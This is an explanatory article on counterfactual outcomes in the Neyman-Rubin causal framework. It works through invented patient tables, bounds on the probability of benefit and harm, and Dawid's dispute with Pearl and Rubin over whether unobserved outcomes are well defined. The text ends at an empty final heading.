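# Counterfactual outcomes in the Neyman-Rubin framework and the dispute over whether they are well defined

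## What is a potential outcome, and why is one always missing?

The Neyman-Rubin framework is a statistical method for defining the effect of a treatment and estimating it from data. It is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, who introduced its notation in 1923, and Donald Rubin, who extended it in the 1970s. Researchers in medicine, epidemiology and economics use it widely, often under the names "potential outcomes framework" or "Rubin causal model". It defines the effect of a drug on a patient as the difference between what happens to that patient with the drug and what would happen to the same patient without it.

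A patient either takes the drug or does not, so either the outcome with the drug or the outcome without it is always missing from the data. Users of the framework still write down both outcomes for each patient, and some also reason about how the two are related in the same person. Philip Dawid, a British statistician, rejects this practice in general. James Robins, an American epidemiologist, and Rubin work within the framework but object to particular uses of it. Much of the disagreement is about whether the unseen outcome is "well defined", a phrase that can mean several things.

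### Units, treatments and outcomes

A *unit* is whatever receives a treatment at one particular time, such as a patient, a school class or a plot of land. A *treatment* is one of two or more conditions that the unit could receive, which can include "no treatment". Let X be the treatment that a unit actually receives, with X = 1 for a drug and X = 0 for no drug. Let Y be the outcome that the researcher records, with Y = 1 for recovery and Y = 0 for no recovery.

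A *potential outcome*, Y(x), is the outcome that a unit would have if it received treatment x, whether or not it does receive it. With two treatments each unit has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). Its *individual treatment effect* is Y(1) − Y(0), and the *average treatment effect* is the mean of the individual effects in a population. Here are six invented patients with every potential outcome filled in, as only an all-knowing observer could fill them in:

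| Patient | Y(1), with the drug | Y(0), without it | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| David | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Elif | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Farid | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Mean | 4/6 | 2/6 | +2/6 |

The drug cures Anna, David and Farid, who would stay ill without it. Elif recovers only without it. Ben recovers either way, and Clara stays ill either way. The average effect is one third, although no single patient has that effect.

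Now suppose that Anna, Clara and Elif take the drug and the other three do not. A researcher who follows the six patients ends up with this:

| Patient | Treatment received | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 0 | ? | 1 | ? |
| Clara | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| David | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| Elif | 1 | 0 | ? | ? |
| Farid | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |

Every row lacks one of its two outcomes, so every individual effect is missing too. One in three treated patients recovered, and so did one in three untreated patients, so a plain comparison of the groups would suggest that the drug has no effect.

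### From field plots to the "fundamental problem"

Neyman's 1923 paper, published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, considers a field of equal plots on which someone wants to compare several crop varieties. Neyman gave each variety an "unknown potential yield" on every plot, although a plot can carry only one variety at a time. He pictured these yields as balls in urns, with one urn for each variety and one ball in it for each plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn makes the balls for that plot disappear from all the other urns, just as sowing the plot with one variety makes it impossible to see what the others would have yielded there.

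Neyman used this model to show that the expected difference between the two varieties' average yields on the sown plots equals the difference between the averages they would have over the whole field. His formula for the spread of the observed difference contained the correlation between the two varieties' yields on the same plot, which he noted could not be calculated directly. This was an early sign of the limits on what anyone can learn from a trial about the two outcomes together.

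*Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (Sabbaghi and Rubin, 2014) traces the paper to Neyman's doctoral dissertation and credits it with the first explicit notation for potential outcomes in completely randomised experiments. The paper went largely unnoticed at the time. But according to *The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020), potential-outcome models had appeared in leading statistics journals by the 1930s, and wide adoption began in the 1980s.

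Statisticians had used potential outcomes only for randomised experiments, in which the researcher assigns treatments by lot. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, also used them to define effects in observational studies, where patients, doctors or circumstances determine who gets which treatment. He told Li and Mealli (2014), in *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin*, that he did not know until the 1990 translation that Neyman had defined potential outcomes, even though the two men had neighbouring offices at Berkeley in the mid-1970s. Rubin recalled suggesting over lunch that observational studies, like experiments, are problems of missing potential outcomes. Neyman replied that causality was "far too speculative in nonrandomized settings" and suggested talking about astronomy instead.

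Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of a treatment on that unit. Holland stressed the word "observe". A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the old one. The problem is easier to overlook with a light switch, because anyone can flick it and compare, but that comparison depends on the assumption that the lamp has not been going on and off by itself.

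### Two ways round it

Holland's "scientific solution" is to fill in the missing value by assuming enough similarity across time or between units. An engineer may assume that a machine's response without the treatment stays the same over time, and that one test doesn't affect the next. She then runs the machine without the treatment, runs it again with the treatment, and subtracts. Or she may assume that two machines are alike, and use the untreated one's response as what the treated one's would have been without the treatment. Holland pointed out that neither assumption can be tested, though careful work can make either one plausible.

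With people the assumptions are much harder to defend. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a person whose headache persisted without aspirin and later went away with it. The person at the earlier time and the person at the later time are two different units, so there are four potential outcomes. Two of them are unknown, including whether the headache would have gone away later without aspirin.

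The "statistical solution" gives up on the individual effect and aims for the average. It rests on a simple property of means:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E is the mean over the population. Computing the left side directly requires both outcomes for every unit, but the right side requires only the means of Y(1) and Y(0), which can come from different units.

Holland warned that if effects vary a good deal from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the person one cares about, however well one estimates it. Neyman was less concerned about such variation. In a 1935 passage that the textbook section *Problem of causal inference* reproduces, he wrote that if treatments have the same average yield, the question whether they affect separate plots differently "seems to be uninteresting and academic". A patient like Elif has more reason than a farmer to ask whether effects vary.

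### Consistency and SUTVA

Researchers have recorded outcomes, and the averages above are averages of potential outcomes. *Consistency* is the assumption that connects the two. The observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment received:

Y = Y(X)

With two treatments, one can also write this as Y = X·Y(1) + (1 − X)·Y(0). For a treated patient, X is 1, so the second term is zero and Y is Y(1). For an untreated patient, X is 0, so the first term is zero and Y is Y(0).

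This presupposes that Y(1) has a single value for each patient. Rubin made this explicit in 1980 as the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA), which has two parts. The first is that a treatment does not come in several versions with different effects. "College education" may fail here, since the type of college and the subject studied may affect later income. The second is that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give vaccination as an example where this fails, since whether a person catches a disease may depend on how many neighbours are vaccinated.

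In symbols, suppose that the units 1 to n receive the treatments x₁, …, xₙ. In principle the outcome of unit i could depend on the whole list. SUTVA reduces that dependence to the unit's own entry:

Yᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Yᵢ(xᵢ)

Without this assumption, each of the six patients above would have 2⁶ = 64 potential outcomes, one for each way of distributing the drug among them, and a table with two outcome columns would not be enough. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* combines both parts of the assumption into one requirement, that each individual has only one potential outcome under each exposure condition.

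### Why randomisation identifies the average effect

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, use an example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. If these figures come from a randomised trial so large that chance error is negligible, then by Holland's argument the difference of 28 percentage points is the average treatment effect.

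1. The target is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the recovery rate if everybody took the drug minus the recovery rate if nobody did.
2. The trial supplies E[Y | X = 1], the recovery rate among the treated. By consistency this equals E[Y(1) | X = 1], the mean of Y(1) among those who took the drug.
3. That is still not E[Y(1)], which is a mean over everybody. If doctors had picked the fittest patients for treatment, the treated group would have a higher mean of Y(1) than the population as a whole.
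4. In a randomised trial a lottery picks the patients. A lottery has no connection with how any patient would respond, so X is statistically independent of Y(1), and E[Y(1) | X = 1] = E[Y(1)]. The same reasoning gives E[Y(0) | X = 0] = E[Y(0)].
5. Therefore the average effect equals E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], which is 0.49 − 0.21 = 0.28.

Step 4 requires the lottery to be independent of Y(1) and of Y(0) separately. The derivation never uses how the two outcomes are paired within a patient. Dawid and Senn, who doubt that potential outcomes exist, get the same 0.28 by subtracting one probability of recovery from the other.

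The argument concerns means over many patients, or over many repetitions of the lottery. In the invented example, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six patients for the drug. Six of them give an estimated effect of two thirds, eight give one third, and six give zero, including the choice of Anna, Clara and Elif. The mean over all 20 is one third, which is the true average effect. The misleading result in the second table was therefore due to chance in a tiny trial, and the remedy is a larger trial.

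Where there is no lottery, a larger study does not help. If the drug has the same effect on everyone, Holland showed, then the difference between the groups is

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = average effect + (E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0])

The term in round brackets is the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had taken the drug. Randomisation makes it zero. Without randomisation, it can be large enough to reverse the sign of the result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates this with 500 simulated patients, for whom treatment lowers a health score by about 0.5 on average. A "perfect doctor" knows every individual effect and treats only the patients whom the treatment will not harm. The treated then score 2.17 points higher than the untreated, because in this simulation they are also the patients who would have done well without treatment. When a coin flip decides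 who is treated, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

### Before and after the treatment

Many writers use "potential outcome" and "counterfactual outcome" interchangeably, but Wang and colleagues separate them by time. Before treatment is assigned, Y(1) and Y(0) are both potential outcomes, and either could still occur. After treatment, one of them is the factual outcome and the other becomes counterfactual.

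Before treatment, one can ask what a patient's chances of recovery would be with the drug and without it. Commenges (2019), in *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach*, observes that this hypothetical question involves no counterfactual, because there is not yet any fact for it to contradict. One answers it by comparing two distributions of outcomes, which in the running example give 49% with the drug and 21% without it. Once a patient has taken the drug and recovered, whether she would have recovered without it is a counterfactual question. The 21% does not settle it, because she belongs to the group that recovered with the drug, and the trial provides no data on how that group would have fared without it.

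An example that Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook illustrates the gap. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin toss. You guess heads and lose. For the next toss, it makes no difference whether you guess heads or tails, since either guess wins half the time. But this toss came up tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000. This backward-looking conclusion requires an extra premise, that the coin would have landed the same way whatever you had guessed. Hardly anyone would question that premise for a coin, but the corresponding premise for a patient, that whatever else was going to happen to her would have happened with or without the drug, is far less secure.

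### What "well defined" can mean

Calling a counterfactual outcome well defined may mean that a value exists for the treatment the unit did not receive. Anna took the drug, and the first table lists 0 as her outcome without it. On this reading, the 0 is a fact about Anna, even though no one will ever observe it. When Li and Mealli asked Rubin whether potential outcomes exist in people as fixed quantities or are a device to facilitate causal inference, he answered "Definitely the latter" and added that science has many such devices. To Dawid and Senn, the idea that potential outcomes really exist makes sense, if at all, only in a fully deterministic universe.

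The phrase can also mean that the two outcomes have a joint distribution, so that a definite share of patients would recover only with the drug and another share only without it. In the first table these shares are three in six and one in six. Anyone who grants every patient two fixed values must also accept this, since the shares follow from counting rows, even if no researcher can do the counting. But a statistician can accept the 49% and the 21% as separate facts about a population without pairing outcomes person by person.

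Finally, "well defined" can mean that the treatment is described precisely enough for Y(x) to have one value. Wang and colleagues cite obesity as the classic failure because people can reach a lower body weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and it is unclear which of these the "effect of obesity" refers to. Someone may have this doubt about obesity without having it about aspirin.

The critics dispute different items on this list. Dawid denies that a unit must have an outcome value for the treatment it did not receive, and therefore that its potential outcomes must have a joint distribution. Robins and Rubin use potential outcomes, but they object to treatments that lack a clear description and to arguments that combine a unit's outcomes under two treatments it could never receive together.

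## What does the joint distribution add, and why can no trial reveal it?

In the running example, 49% of patients recover with the treatment and 21% without it. These rates give the *marginal distributions* of Y(1) and Y(0), which describe each potential outcome taken alone. They do not determine how many patients recover only if treated, or only if untreated, because that depends on the joint distribution.

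### A table with one free number

Let b be the *probability of benefit*, the share of patients who recover only if treated. The 49% who recover with the treatment are these patients plus those who recover either way, so the share who recover either way is 0.49 − b. The same reasoning fills in the other cells:

| | Recovers without treatment | Stays ill without treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
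| Recovers with treatment | 0.49 − b | b | 0.49 |
| Stays ill with treatment | b − 0.28 | 0.79 − b | 0.51 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1 |

The bottom left cell is the *probability of harm*, the share who recover only if untreated. No cell can be negative, so b, the probability of benefit, must lie between 28% and 49%, and the probability of harm between 0 and 21%, as Dawid and Senn also calculate. Every value of b in that range fits the trial because it gives the same totals.

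The two ends of the range for b correspond to very different treatments. If b is 0.28, the treatment cures 28% of patients and harms nobody. If b is 0.49, it cures 49% and prevents the recovery of another 21%, and no patient would recover both with and without it. Some writers would count that possible 21% against the treatment, but Dawid and Senn oppose doing so.

Enrolling more patients doesn't help, because each patient receives one treatment and so adds evidence about a row total or a column total, never about a cell. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) describes the gap as one of pairing, since a randomised trial does not show which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same person. Dawid takes this as a reason to do without potential outcomes, though one can also read it as a limit on what anyone can learn about them.

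For any two recovery rates p₁ (treated) and p₀ (untreated), *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* gives the bounds as

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ probability of benefit ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

The bounds meet only if recovery is certain or impossible under one of the treatments. For example, if nobody recovers without the drug, every recovery with it is a benefit.

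One way to choose a value is to assume that the two outcomes are independent, which makes benefit 0.49 × 0.79, or about 39%, and harm about 11%. Independence is almost always unrealistic, though, since a patient in good general health is likely to do better either way. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, report that a positive association between the outcomes is often a reasonable assumption. Under that assumption, 39% and 11% are upper limits in the running example.

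Koch and Imai (2026), in *A General Framework for Identifying the Joint Potential Outcome Distribution*, state that, with no further assumption about how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired, a trial identifies the average of a quantity if and only if that quantity is a sum of terms that each contain only one potential outcome. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) meets this condition, but the indicator of benefit, Y(1) × (1 − Y(0)), does not, because it contains the product Y(1)Y(0).

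### Outcomes on a scale

Suppose the outcome is a health score, with a mean of 1 among the treated, a mean of 0 among the untreated, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The average effect is 1. The variance of the individual effect also depends on r, the correlation between a person's two scores:

Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

If the two scores together follow a normal distribution, the share of people whom the treatment makes worse off follows from r:

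| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the individual effect | Share worse off with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 16% |
| 0 | 1.41 | about 24% |
| −1 | 2 | about 31% |

All four rows produce the same two bell curves in the trial.

Joint normality is an assumption about how the two outcomes are paired, and the range is wider without it. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) restates limits that Makarov proved in 1982, under which the share of people worse off is at most 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is largest at a score of 0.5, which 69% of the untreated but only 31% of the treated fall below. That gap is 38 percentage points, so up to 62% of people could be worse off. In that extreme pairing, 62% lose a tiny amount and the other 38% gain about 2.6 points each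 on the score.

Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, trace the problem to Kolmogorov and correct several later statements of the bounds. The bounds can be very wide in practice. For example, *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a study of repayment plans for pawnshop loans, puts the share of borrowers who gain on one measure of benefit between 28% and 96%.

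### Neyman's variance formula

The joint distribution also affects the precision of the estimated average effect. Suppose that n₁ of n patients receive the treatment by lot and n₀ do not. Neyman's formula for the variance of the estimated average effect is

V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀ − Vₑ/n

V₁ and V₀ are the variances of Y(1) and Y(0) among all n patients, and Vₑ is the variance of the patients' individual effects. All three use the divisor n − 1. A researcher can estimate V₁ from the treated patients and V₀ from the untreated ones. Vₑ depends on the correlation between a patient's two outcomes, which Neyman could not calculate.

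For the six invented patients, V₁ and V₀ are both 4/15 and Vₑ is 2/3, so the formula gives a variance of 1/15. This equals the variance of the estimates across the 20 possible lotteries.

The last term has a minus sign because the lottery changes the estimate less when patients' two outcomes go in opposite directions. A patient who would do well if treated and badly if untreated raises the estimate in either group. When the outcomes go in the same direction, a healthy patient raises the estimate if treated and lowers it if untreated, so the estimate depends heavily on the lottery.

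The usual estimate drops the last term. Since a variance cannot be negative, the estimate is on average too large or exactly right, so statisticians call it conservative. For the six patients it would be 8/45, more than two and a half times the true value. In a trial of the running example with 500 patients in each arm, the conservative standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, while the true one is about 2.5 points if 28% of patients benefit and about 1.4 points if 49% do.

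This matters only when the target is the average effect among the trial's own patients. If those patients are a random sample from a much larger population and the target is that population's average effect, the last term disappears and the two-term formula is correct.

### No effect on anyone, or no effect on average

The same gap separates two meanings of "the treatment has no effect". Neyman's hypothesis is that Y(1) and Y(0) have the same average. The hypothesis textbooks attribute to Ronald Fisher, who founded the modern theory of randomised experiments, is that Y(1) equals Y(0) for every unit.

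Suppose that 30% of patients recover in each arm. Neyman's hypothesis of no average effect then holds. Fisher's hypothesis of no effect on any patient may also hold, but a treatment that cures 30% of patients and prevents recovery in another 30% would give the same trial result. A trial can refute Fisher's hypothesis, for instance if the treatment widens the spread of blood pressure without changing the average, but it cannot confirm it, because identical distributions in the two arms are compatible with many pairings of individual outcomes.

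Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, therefore argues that any test we can perform addresses a weaker hypothesis, such as that all the observed values come from one distribution. He considers this a perfectly good meaning of "no effect". He also recalls Neyman's finding that the standard test is unbiased for the hypothesis about averages in a simple randomised experiment, but not in a Latin square, a layout in which each treatment appears once in every row and column of a field. For the test to be unbiased there, one must assume that the treatment has the same effect on every plot.

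The attribution to Fisher is disputed. Battey and Edgar (2026), in *Treatment Effect*, follow the statistician R. A. Bailey in calling it a historical misnomer. They argue that Fisher assumed a treatment adds the same amount to every unit's outcome on a suitable scale.

### Covariates that narrow the bounds

Information about patients before treatment can narrow the bounds. Suppose that a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups:

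| | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without it | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 80–90% | 0–10% |
| Group B | 8% | 32% | 0–8% | 24–32% |
| All patients | 49% | 21% | 40–49% | 12–21% |

The overall recovery rates are still 49% and 21%, but harm can no longer be zero. In group B the treatment lowers the recovery rate by 24 points, so it must harm at least 24% of that group, which is 12% of all patients.

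A covariate can predict recovery well without narrowing the bounds. If the recovery rates were 60% and 30% in one group and 38% and 12% in the other, the overall bounds would remain 28–49% and 0–21%. Dawid and Senn show that the interval shrinks only if the groups differ in the sign of the treatment effect, or if the two recovery rates add up to more than 100% in one group and less than 100% in another. It shrinks to a point only if, in every group, at least one treatment makes the outcome certain.

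### Monotonicity and additivity

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, so that Y(1) is at least as large as Y(0) for every unit. In the running example, it implies that the treatment benefits 28% of patients and harms none. Researchers can refute monotonicity but cannot verify it. It is false if the treatment lowers the recovery rate in any group of patients defined before treatment, as in group B. Even if the treatment raises the rate in every group examined, it may still harm some people within those groups.

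For outcomes with three or more levels, monotonicity is not enough to identify the joint distribution, as Koch and Imai prove. Suppose patients can be ill, improved or well. In one population, the treatment moves half the patients from ill to improved and the other half from improved to well. In another, it moves half from ill to well and leaves the other half improved. The treatment harms nobody in either population, and the trial results are the same. The joint distribution can be identified if we also assume that the treatment moves no patient more than one level, because this excludes the second population.

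Koch and Imai also give a general test of whether an assumption of this kind is strong enough to identify the joint distribution. For each pair of response patterns that the assumption allows, one counts the treatments under which both patterns give the same outcome. The joint distribution is identifiable exactly when the matrix of these counts is invertible. Otherwise, the shares of patients with each pattern could be different without changing any trial result.

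*Unit-treatment additivity* is the assumption that the treatment has the same effect on every unit. Under this assumption, Y(1) and Y(0) are perfectly correlated, and the distributions in the two arms have the same shape and spread. A difference in spread therefore refutes additivity, but equal spreads do not confirm it, since the health scores above fit both additivity and a correlation of zero. Additivity is impossible for recovery in the running example, because an individual effect can only be −1, 0 or 1 and so cannot be 0.28 for everyone.

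A weaker assumption, *rank preservation*, lets effects vary but keeps people in the same order when ranked by outcome. A person at the 70th percentile without the treatment would also be at the 70th percentile with it. *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) uses either this assumption or its reverse to identify averages that depend on both potential outcomes. Under the reverse, people with the highest outcomes without treatment would have the lowest with it. Rank preservation is plausible when two treatments differ only in dose or manner of delivery, and the reverse is plausible when they suit opposite kinds of people.

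### New ways to identify the pairing

Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, identify the joint distribution from several trials of the same treatment. They assume that, among patients who would have the same outcome without treatment, the chance of recovery with treatment is the same in every trial. The recovery rate without treatment must also differ between trials.

Suppose that a second trial has recovery rates of 59% with treatment and 41% without it. Let u be the chance that a patient who would stay ill untreated recovers if treated, and let v be the chance that a patient who would recover untreated also recovers if treated. The two trials give two equations:

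0.49 = 0.79u + 0.21v

0.59 = 0.59u + 0.41v

The solution is u = 0.385 and v = 0.885. In the first trial, benefit is then 0.79 × 0.385, or about 30%, and harm is 0.21 × 0.115, or about 2%.

With three or more trials there are more equations than unknowns, so researchers can check whether one pair of values fits all of them. Wu and Mao did this with ten trials of chemotherapy for colon cancer, covering 9,102 patients. They estimated that the treatment would save 27.5% of the patients who would die within five years without it, and that 5.4% of those who would survive without it would die if treated, though the confidence interval for the second figure includes zero. The check did not reject the assumption, but this is weak support because such a test can miss violations.

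Shahn and Madigan (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study*, apply the method within one trial, using groups of patients in place of separate trials. The groups must differ in how they would fare untreated, but among people with the same untreated outcome, group membership must make no difference to the treated outcome. They argue that both conditions can hold exactly only in unusual cases. Two people may stay ill untreated for different reasons, and those reasons may affect both how they respond to the treatment and which group they are likely to belong to.

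They tested the method on a large experiment that sent people letters urging them to vote. When they grouped people by sex, age or past voting, the estimated probability that someone who would vote without a letter would also vote with one was above 1 each time, which is impossible. After they adjusted for other covariates, the estimate was exactly 1, which would mean that the letters deterred nobody. They also estimated that 5.4% of the people who would not have voted without a letter voted because of one. But their usual confidence intervals were invalid because the estimate of 1 was at the edge of the possible range.

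Another approach assumes that a person's two potential outcomes are independent given the covariates. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses this assumption to compare each person's outcomes with and without treatment. In one worked case, comparing the two populations gives odds of 1.12 in favour of the treatment, while the within-person comparison gives 0.85, which counts against it. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the verdict, and the within-person measure depends on an assumption that no trial can check.

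Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, predicts the missing outcome from the observed one. The method needs the correlation r between the two outcomes among people with the same covariates, and a normal-type pattern of dependence. For the health scores above, the predicted treated score for an untreated person with score y is 1 + r·y. Someone who scored 2 without treatment is predicted to score 1 with it if r is 0, 2 if r is 0.5, and 3 if r is 1, so the predicted effect can be a loss, no change or a gain.

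Bodik proves that populations with different correlations between a person's two potential outcomes can produce identical data and still require different predictions. He reports that the correlation was positive in more than 30 real datasets, and usually above 0.5. These figures rest on indirect evidence because nobody observes both outcomes in one person, and Bodik recommends trying a range of values. Conformal inference, a way of building prediction intervals with a guaranteed error rate, does not require knowing the correlation, but Wu and Wang note that its intervals for individual effects are often wide.

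### If both outcomes were visible

Battey and Edgar ask whether the average of individual differences would be a good measure even if no outcomes were missing. They imagine that every person has a perfect copy and that only one of the two receives the treatment.

Suppose that each patient recovers at some constant rate, and that the treatment adds 2 recoveries per year to everyone's rate. The average difference in the logarithm of recovery time still depends on the untreated rate. For patients whose untreated rate is 0.1 per year, the treatment cuts the mean recovery time from ten years to under six months, and the difference in logarithms is about 3.0. For patients whose untreated rate is 20 per year, it cuts the mean from about 18 days to 17, and the difference is about 0.1. The average over a trial therefore depends on who enrols and does not carry over to other patients.

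Similarly, a treatment that multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by 3.6 raises a 21% chance of recovery to 49%, a gain of 28 points, but raises a 90% chance to only 97%. Battey and Edgar would report the odds multiplier and use patients' characteristics to explain any remaining differences between them.

Defenders of the average reply that it lets effects differ between people and needs no model of the outcome. Battey and Edgar accept that a wrong model is the most legitimate worry about their own approach, since a wrong model can also make results unstable. Their criticism of the average doesn't depend on counterfactuals, because someone who subtracts 21% from 49% without believing in potential outcomes gets a number that depends just as much on who was in the trial.

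## Why does Dawid reject counterfactual outcomes, and what have others replied?

Dawid has objected to the framework almost since Rubin began working on it. In the early 1970s, he attended a seminar Rubin gave on potential outcomes at University College London and thought the approach was "absolutely the wrong way to go about things". He told Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, that he and Rubin had disagreed over it for about 50 years.

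Dawid set out his full case much later, in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). He argued that counterfactual outcomes are unnecessary for predicting what a treatment will do, and that they can mislead. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* printed the article with his rejoinder and seven comments, by David Cox; George Casella and Stephen Schwartz; Judea Pearl; Robins and Sander Greenland; Rubin; Glenn Shafer; and Larry Wasserman.

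### Models that no data can tell apart

Dawid's argument starts from what anyone could observe. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) restates it with the example of a headache. Let Y(1) be how long the headache lasts if the sufferer takes an aspirin, and Y(0) how long it lasts if she does not. She can measure either one but not both, so she can never measure the difference between them, which is Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference. Dawid therefore distinguishes this difference from ordinary missing data, such as the result of a blood sample that the laboratory lost, which someone could have measured.

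The next step is that statisticians can disagree about such a quantity while agreeing about all possible data. Liu (2008), in *A Review of Causal Inference*, sets out Dawid's example. A person's outcome under treatment i is

Yᵢ = θᵢ + β + γᵢ

Here θᵢ is the average outcome under treatment i, β is a deviation the person would show under either treatment, and γᵢ is a deviation she would show only under treatment i. A trial shows the total spread of outcomes in each arm, but not how much comes from β and how much from γ. Statistician A attributes all of it to γ, B attributes all of it to β, and C splits it equally.

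With the health scores of the previous section (mean 1 with treatment, mean 0 without it, standard deviation 1 in both arms), the three statisticians correspond to correlations of 0, 1 and 0.5 between a person's two scores. Suppose that a treated patient scores −0.5. They then draw these conclusions about her:

| Statistician | Correlation between a person's two scores | Expected effect on this patient |
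|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0.5 | +0.25 |

A thinks the treatment probably harmed her, and B is certain it helped her by a full point. No trial, however large, could show which of them is right.

Dawid then applies a rule that he calls *Jeffreys's law*, after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys: if no observation could distinguish two models, they should lead to the same inferences. The rule comes from Dawid's work on forecasting, where a theorem supports it. Suppose one model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss, and another gives it 50% plus 40/n percentage points on toss n, so 90% on the first toss. Any event that is certain under one model is also certain under the other, so no sequence of tosses could rule out just one of them. By the hundredth toss, the two forecasts are 50% and 50.4%, so it hardly matters which model one uses.

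A, B and C also agree on their forecasts for both arms of every trial, yet they draw different conclusions about the individual effect, and more data never brings those conclusions closer. Dawid counts this against any framework in which such conclusions can be stated. Assuming unit-treatment additivity, which amounts to adopting B's position, would remove the ambiguity, but he considers that assumption just as arbitrary.

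Liu offers Lord's paradox, a puzzle the psychologist Frederic Lord published in 1967, as another violation of the law. A university wants to know how its dining-hall diet affects students' weight. Men average 180 pounds in both September and June, and women average 130 in both months. One statistician looks at the average gains, finds none, and concludes that the diet has no effect on either sex. Another compares men and women who had the same weight in September, finds that the men weigh more in June, and concludes that the diet adds more weight to men than to women.

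Each conclusion depends on an assumption about what the students would otherwise have weighed in June, and the data fit both assumptions because no student ate any other diet. The first statistician assumes that the students would have kept their September weight. The second assumes that each extra pound in September would have meant b extra pounds in June, where b is the slope found in the data. Under the second assumption, the diet adds 50 × (1 − b) pounds more to men than to women, which is 10 pounds if b is 0.8.

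This case supports Dawid less than A, B and C do. The university could give some students a different diet next year and see which assumption holds, so the problem is the lack of a control group, which would hinder any method. Liu also counts the paradox as a success for the framework, because Holland and Rubin used potential outcomes to expose the hidden assumptions.

### The charge of fatalism

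Dawid also objects that a full table of potential outcomes implies what he calls *fatalism*. The table lists Anna's outcome without the drug as settled before anyone decides whether to treat her, "waiting only to be uncovered by suitable experimentation", in a phrase that Liu quotes. After the decision she might catch an infection, forget her tablets or find a better doctor, yet both entries in her row stay the same. Dawid and Senn make the same objection when they say that potential outcomes make sense, if at all, only in a deterministic universe.

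In 2004 Dawid wanted a method that works whether or not the universe is deterministic, and he did not deny that it is. He saw no contradiction in believing that everything has a sufficient cause while giving a patient a 21% chance of recovery based on the information available.

Shafer (2001), in *Comments on “Estimating Causal Effects” by Maldonado and Greenland*, illustrates the worry with a mother who tells her child that wearing a jacket would have prevented a cold. If the child could have decided differently about the jacket, then the child and everyone else could also have acted differently in other ways that affect health, and it is not clear which of those other actions to hold fixed.

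Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, answers with the *structural causal model*, which represents the outcome as a fixed function of the treatment x and of unobserved background factors u:

y = f(x, u)

Pearl, in *Comment*, his reply to Dawid's article, concedes that the model looks "horridly fatalistic" if u stands for a person's identity. He instead takes u to include everything that might affect the person's reaction, whether it operates before or after the treatment. For any given u, a patient who either takes a treatment or does not must follow one of four patterns, recovering either way, never, only with the treatment, or only without it. If u varies from case to case with some probability distribution, each pattern has a probability, and these are the four cells of the table in the previous section. The joint distribution that Dawid calls metaphysical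 therefore follows from the model.

This removes the impression that a patient is doomed from birth to respond in a certain way. But u now includes events after the treatment, and the comparison makes sense only if those events would have been the same under the other treatment. The model is also deterministic once u is complete. Pearl accepts this and cites the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held that randomness only reflects our ignorance. Pearl thinks only quantum phenomena might conflict with this view.

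*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) attributes the disagreement mainly to whether any probabilistic causal model can meaningfully be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables. Pearl holds that it can, and Dawid denies it. It is always mathematically possible to add a variable that decides the outcome, but they dispute whether that variable corresponds to anything real. The paper develops an account of counterfactuals for cases in which no realistic variable would make the model deterministic.

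Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, thinks the question makes little difference in medicine, because some variation always remains unexplained in systems as complex as patients, and effects are probabilistic in practice. That is true when estimating an average effect, but not when estimating the share of patients who recover only if treated, because that share is defined only if each patient has a definite outcome under each treatment.

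### Two questions about aspirin

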